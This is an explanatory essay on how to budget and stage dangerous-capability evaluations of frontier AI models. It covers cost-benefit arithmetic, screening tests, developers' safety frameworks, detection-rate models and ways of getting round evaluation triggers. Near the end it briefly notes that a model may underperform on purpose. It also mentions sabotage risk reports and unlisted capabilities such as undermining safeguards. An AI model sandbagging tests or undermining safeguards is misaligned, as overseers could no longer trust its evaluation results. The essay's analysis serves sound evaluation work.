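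| Chance of the hazard | Best choice without the test | Value of the test after its price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | −$0.10 million |
| 5% | Release | $1.5 million |
| 10% | Add safeguards | $1.2 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | −$0.04 million |

At 20%, the test misses so many real hazards that the developer learns little from a clean result and does slightly better to spend the money on safeguards.

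### When nobody knows the probability or the harm

The $50 million could be an average. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model with the hazard had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $100 billion of avoidable damage, the expected harm would be $50 million, even though the model would most likely cause no harm.

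Before accounting for false alarms, the test's benefit is $20 million if the chance is 1 in 200, $2 million if it is 1 in 2,000, and $200,000 if it is 1 in 20,000. The last figure only just covers the test's price. No evaluator could determine from today's evidence which of these chances is right. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing tests of the same threat, where the uncertain harm cancels out, than for setting the total budget.

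Multiplying a best guess of the probability by a best guess of the harm can also misstate a test's expected benefit. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, the hazard has a 1% chance of being present and would cause $10 million of harm. In the other, the chance is 9% and the harm is $90 million. The averages are still 5% and $50 million, but the test's expected benefit is about $3.3 million, not $2 million, because the hazard is more likely in the scenario where it would do more harm. Evaluators should therefore calculate the benefit in each scenario before averaging.

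### Why variance explained is a poor substitute

None of these quantities appears in the formulas for variance explained. If the harm from a narrow hazard were 100 times greater, a test for it would have 100 times the benefit but would explain the same amount of variance.

A test also ranks lower when few models get a positive result, because its results then have low variance and entropy. But a rare positive may be the one result that would stop a release.

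Variance can also come from differences that don't affect any decision. If a safeguard applies at a score of 80 and the models score between 10 and 40, the test may separate them clearly, but none is near the threshold. An evaluator can reasonably use variance explained to shorten a measure of general ability, but to decide whether to keep a test of a particular threat, they need at least a rough guess of how likely the threat is and how much harm it could do.

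### A cheap screen and the hazards it misses

Testing in stages means running a cheap screen on every model and the full evaluation only on models that trigger it. Suppose a screen of general ability catches 90% of hazards that are tied to general capability but only 20% of narrow ones. If a fifth of all hazards are narrow, it catches

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

Of the 24% that it misses, two-thirds are narrow, although narrow hazards are only a fifth of the total.

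A screen can catch 20% of narrow hazards without measuring them. If it sends the fifth of models with the highest general scores to the full evaluation, and a narrow hazard is equally likely at any general score, that group will include a fifth of the models with the hazard by chance. To catch 80% this way, the evaluator would have to send 80% of models to the full evaluation, which would remove most of the savings.

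Repeating the screen doesn't help much either, because a model that lacks biology knowledge but excels at breaking into networks will get nearly the same general score every time. If the runs were independent, two would catch 99% of the general hazards and 36% of the narrow ones, or 86% overall. Because they aren't, any number of runs will catch at most all the general hazards and the same 20% of the narrow ones, or 84% overall. Adding a direct test that finds 80% of the narrow hazards the screen missed would raise the total from 76% to about 89% with only one run of each.

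When the screen catches a hazard, the model goes on to the full evaluation, which may still miss it. If the full evaluation detects 80% of the hazards in models that reach it, the two stages together detect about 61%.

Suppose the screen costs $5,000 and flags a fifth of models for a full evaluation that costs $200,000. The average cost per model falls from $200,000 to $45,000, but the share of hazards that the developer detects also falls, from 80% to 61%. If a model has a 5% chance of posing a hazard and detection would avoid $50 million of harm, the extra missed hazards cost an average of about $480,000 per model, three times the saving. Ignoring false alarms, the screen is worth using only if the chance of a hazard is below about 1.6%. It therefore suits models that are probably harmless, such as small updates, much better than a developer's strongest new model.

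A second stage can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, the direct test flags 13.5% of models. Suppose a follow-up test costs $100,000, clears 90% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the real hazards. Averaged over all models, the follow-up costs $13,500 per model, saves $256,500 in false alarms and loses $100,000 in missed hazards, for a net gain of $143,000. If it wrongly cleared 15% of the real hazards, the losses would exceed the savings.

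### How developers stage their tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think is holding attackers back, and takes a few days to a couple of weeks. A threat simulation plays out a large part of an attack, for example by having novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model.

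Developers often test in stages, first comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model already judged safe. If the new model scores lower, it may need no further testing. Developers may also start with subsets of larger benchmarks and run the full set only if the scores come close to an area of concern. For this comparison, the Frontier Model Forum favours benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can infer what a model can do in dangerous fields without testing each one exhaustively.

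A compressed portfolio relies on the same reasoning, so it too can miss narrow hazards. The forum recognises this weakness and suggests that experts look for models with ordinary general scores but better results in a narrow, risky field. It adds that a new ability to help with laboratory work may justify a thorough assessment even if the model is below the frontier on general benchmarks. It also notes that some developers exempt models trained with little computing power, but do not exempt specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

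The forum suggests running threat simulations periodically, not for every model, because they are so expensive. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial were scheduled for almost 24,000 hours in total, which would cost about $716,000 at an assumed $30 an hour.

OpenAI divides its tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", which can include expert attacks on the model and laboratory studies. Every model covered by the Preparedness Framework goes through the scalable evaluations before deployment. For each evaluation, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below all of these scores, an internal safety group may recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive. Because the scalable evaluations target the listed threats directly, they should miss fewer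 narrow hazards than a screen of general ability would, provided the threat is on the list.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, a low score on these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI's upcoming model Astra is a recent example. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 7, 2026) announced that the company's evaluations, together with expert assessments, could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that the model had reached that level. The second stage took 25 days, much longer than the week that some outside evaluators have had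 with a model. Between those dates, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, so these stages may change.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a different trigger for full assessments. A new frontier model normally gets a full assessment of its dangerous capabilities before its first external release. For later versions of the same model, staff check for a material change in capability, using factors such as the model's size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the tests for specific threats. Another full assessment is needed only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier argument that its risks were acceptable.

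A version trained to be better at hacking could pass the benchmark part of this check if its general scores didn't change. Whether Google noticed would then depend on what staff knew about the training and whether they ran the light threat tests, which the framework makes optional. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

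Anthropic now relies more on a regular schedule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy does not fix in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. By contrast, version 2.2 let the company deploy a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds.

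Part of the reason may be that some tests no longer settle the question. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, without first deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. This fits the upper limit in the worked example. Once a hazard is fairly likely and the available test can't exclude it, the money may do more good elsewhere.

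Fixed dates can also lead to rushed work. To avoid this, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six in 2024, after its staff had finished one round three days late while improving their methods.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses both dates and events to schedule evaluations. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points based on factors such as time, training compute or wider access to the model. They also agree to carry out a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Developers choose the exact trigger points, so it matters a lot whether they base them on general capability alone.

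### How detection depends on where the tests are

Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend money on tests near the current level of capability or on harder ones that no model can pass yet. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They place every test on one scale of danger. If a model's true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests fail to detect the crossing is

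exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

where r(u) describes how well the evaluator tests at danger level u. If r is constant, the chance of a miss is exp(−r × (y − y*)). It shrinks as the model goes further past the threshold, because more and more tests could reveal what the model can do.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If r is 0.5 throughout, the chance of having missed the crossing by the time models reach level 10 is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If r falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or about 41%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%.

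Testing four times as intensively below level 6 cuts the 41% to about 9%. The drop is large because each extra unit of r multiplies the chance of a miss by the same fraction. More intensive testing also detects the crossing sooner. If danger rises by one level at each step, raising a constant r from 0.5 to 2 cuts the average time to detection from 1.5 steps to half a step.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests close to current models and tests of more severe danger. An evaluator who funds only tests near today's models will increasingly underestimate how dangerous new ones are. If the whole budget goes to tests at a distant threshold, the evaluator won't see models approaching it and may conclude that there is no hurry. Bova and colleagues also simulated developers who cut spending on new tests as competition grew. The early tests kept the estimates accurate for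 a while, but models advanced beyond what those tests covered, and the estimates were far too low just after models crossed the threshold. An evaluator who starts late also has to build more tests in less time and knows less about the trend.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that r is hard to estimate for real evaluations. They also assume that there are no false alarms and that danger has a single dimension, which would mean that a biology test could help detect dangerous hacking ability. If the two abilities are separate, each needs its own r, and biology testing will not lower the chance of missing a crossing in hacking. The recommendation to include tests that current models fail still holds, and it conflicts with selection methods that drop a test because every earlier model scored zero.

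### One portfolio and what it costs

These results suggest a portfolio with three parts: a short measure of general ability, a direct test of each threat, and a random check on the tests left out. In the invented budget below, the evaluator has 30 other tests, which cost an average of $15,000 each, and runs three of them, chosen at random, on each model. Each attempt at a network attack costs $50, as the quickest successful attack on Zero Energy did. The AI research test is two rounds of PaperBench at its published price of $9,500.

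| Part | What the evaluator runs | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1,000 random questions and 100 programming tasks | $2,000 |
| Network attacks | 20 attempts at each of 3 simulated networks | $3,000 |
| Biological weapons | 300 troubleshooting questions and sessions with experts | $40,000 |
| Automated AI research | 20 papers to reproduce, twice | $19,000 |
| Audit | 3 of the 30 dropped tests, chosen at random | $45,000 |
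| **Total** | | **$109,000** |

Running all 30 dropped tests instead of three would bring the total to $514,000. The table excludes human trials because the evaluator would run them about once a year and apply the results to several models.

The questions for general ability are a random sample because carefully chosen subsets did badly on models stronger than those used for calibration. Every threat keeps its direct test, however strongly that test correlates with the others. A $40,000 biology test that detects a $50 million hazard 80% of the time pays for itself if the chance of the hazard is at least 0.1%, before counting false alarms.

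The threshold should determine the number of attempts. Twenty straight failures on one network rule out success rates above about 14% if the attempts are independent. Ruling out a 1% rate would take 299 straight failures and about $15,000, which is less than the biology test costs. A sequential test could stop sooner for a model that clearly succeeds.

Before running the audit, the evaluator predicts each dropped test's score, with a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time. If the ranges are right and the errors are independent, two or more of the three audited scores will fall outside their ranges for only about 3% of models. After ten models, the evaluator will have 30 comparisons and should expect about three scores outside their ranges. Seven or more would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, and would be good evidence that the predictions no longer work.

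The audit is much worse at catching a particular hazard. If only one of the 30 dropped tests would reveal it, the audit has a 10% chance of including that test. Even if four models in a row had the same hazard, the chance of running that test at least once would be only 34%, so the audit can't replace the direct tests. The evaluator can pick tests of severe threats more often than others, but should record the chance of picking each test so they can still use the results to correct the estimated average for the whole suite.

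The evaluator also needs rules, written in advance, for restoring the full suite. It should run in full when:

- the model's general score is higher than that of any fully tested model, or much lower than expected
- the model has a new tool, handles a new kind of input or has had specialist training in a risky field
- a direct test comes close to its threshold
- two of the three audited scores fall outside their ranges
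- six months have passed since the last full run

An unexpectedly low score is on the list because it may come from a faulty test or a model underperforming on purpose, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

If these rules require the full suite for a quarter of models, the average cost per model is about $210,000, 59% less than running the full suite on every model. But a developer's strongest new model will nearly always trigger the first rule and cost the full $514,000 to test, so most of the savings come from smaller models and minor updates.

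### Keeping dropped tests alive

Dropped tests still cost money to maintain because software changes, experts move to other jobs, and questions leak. If upkeep costs $10,000 a year per test, maintaining 30 dropped tests costs $300,000 a year. An evaluator who tests one model a year saves $405,000 by running the portfolio instead of the full suite, so upkeep takes about three-quarters of the saving. With eight models a year, upkeep takes less than a tenth, provided that few of them trigger a full run.

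An evaluator who brings back a dropped test may also have no recent results to compare with the new score, because with three audits per model, each dropped test runs about once for every ten models. If the full suite takes three weeks, an outside evaluator with one week of access can't restore it, even if the rules require it. The developer would have to agree beforehand to extend the access if a trigger fires.

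### Getting round the triggers

A developer that knows the threshold for a full evaluation can keep each update just below it. Suppose the threshold is a five-point improvement on the core. If the evaluator compares each version only with the one before, five updates of four points each would add up to 20 points without triggering a full evaluation. Google avoids this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full assessment.

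Even without bad intentions, staff under pressure to release a model may avoid tests by describing a change as minor or putting off a capability that would trigger a month of testing. The random audit is harder to prepare for, as long as the evaluator draws the tests after the developer has finished the model. A calendar rule also helps, because developers can't avoid it by keeping improvements small.

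### Threats that are not on the list

Every step in this budget starts from a list of threats. An unlisted hazard has no estimated probability, estimated harm or direct test, so the calculation allocates it no money.

Developers' lists of dangerous capabilities already differ. Google sets a critical level for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that could do large-scale harm. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, and its Frontier Governance Framework suggests that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. A portfolio built from OpenAI's tracked categories would therefore lack the direct test of manipulation that one built from Google's list would include.

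The way developers draw up the lists can also leave gaps. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability closely is that someone can measure it. Capabilities that fail the criteria can go on a separate research list, which currently includes the ability to replicate without human help and to undermine safeguards. This is sensible for a company that has to act on test results, but a threat can lack a regular test because it is hard to measure rather than unlikely.

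The Frontier Model Forum adds that most assessments test one model at a time. An attacker might use one model to plan and another to carry out the plan, and neither would look dangerous alone. The random audit can't detect this either, because it draws only on existing tests. An evaluator can set aside part of the budget for experts to look for dangerous uses without a fixed script, then turn what they find into new direct tests.
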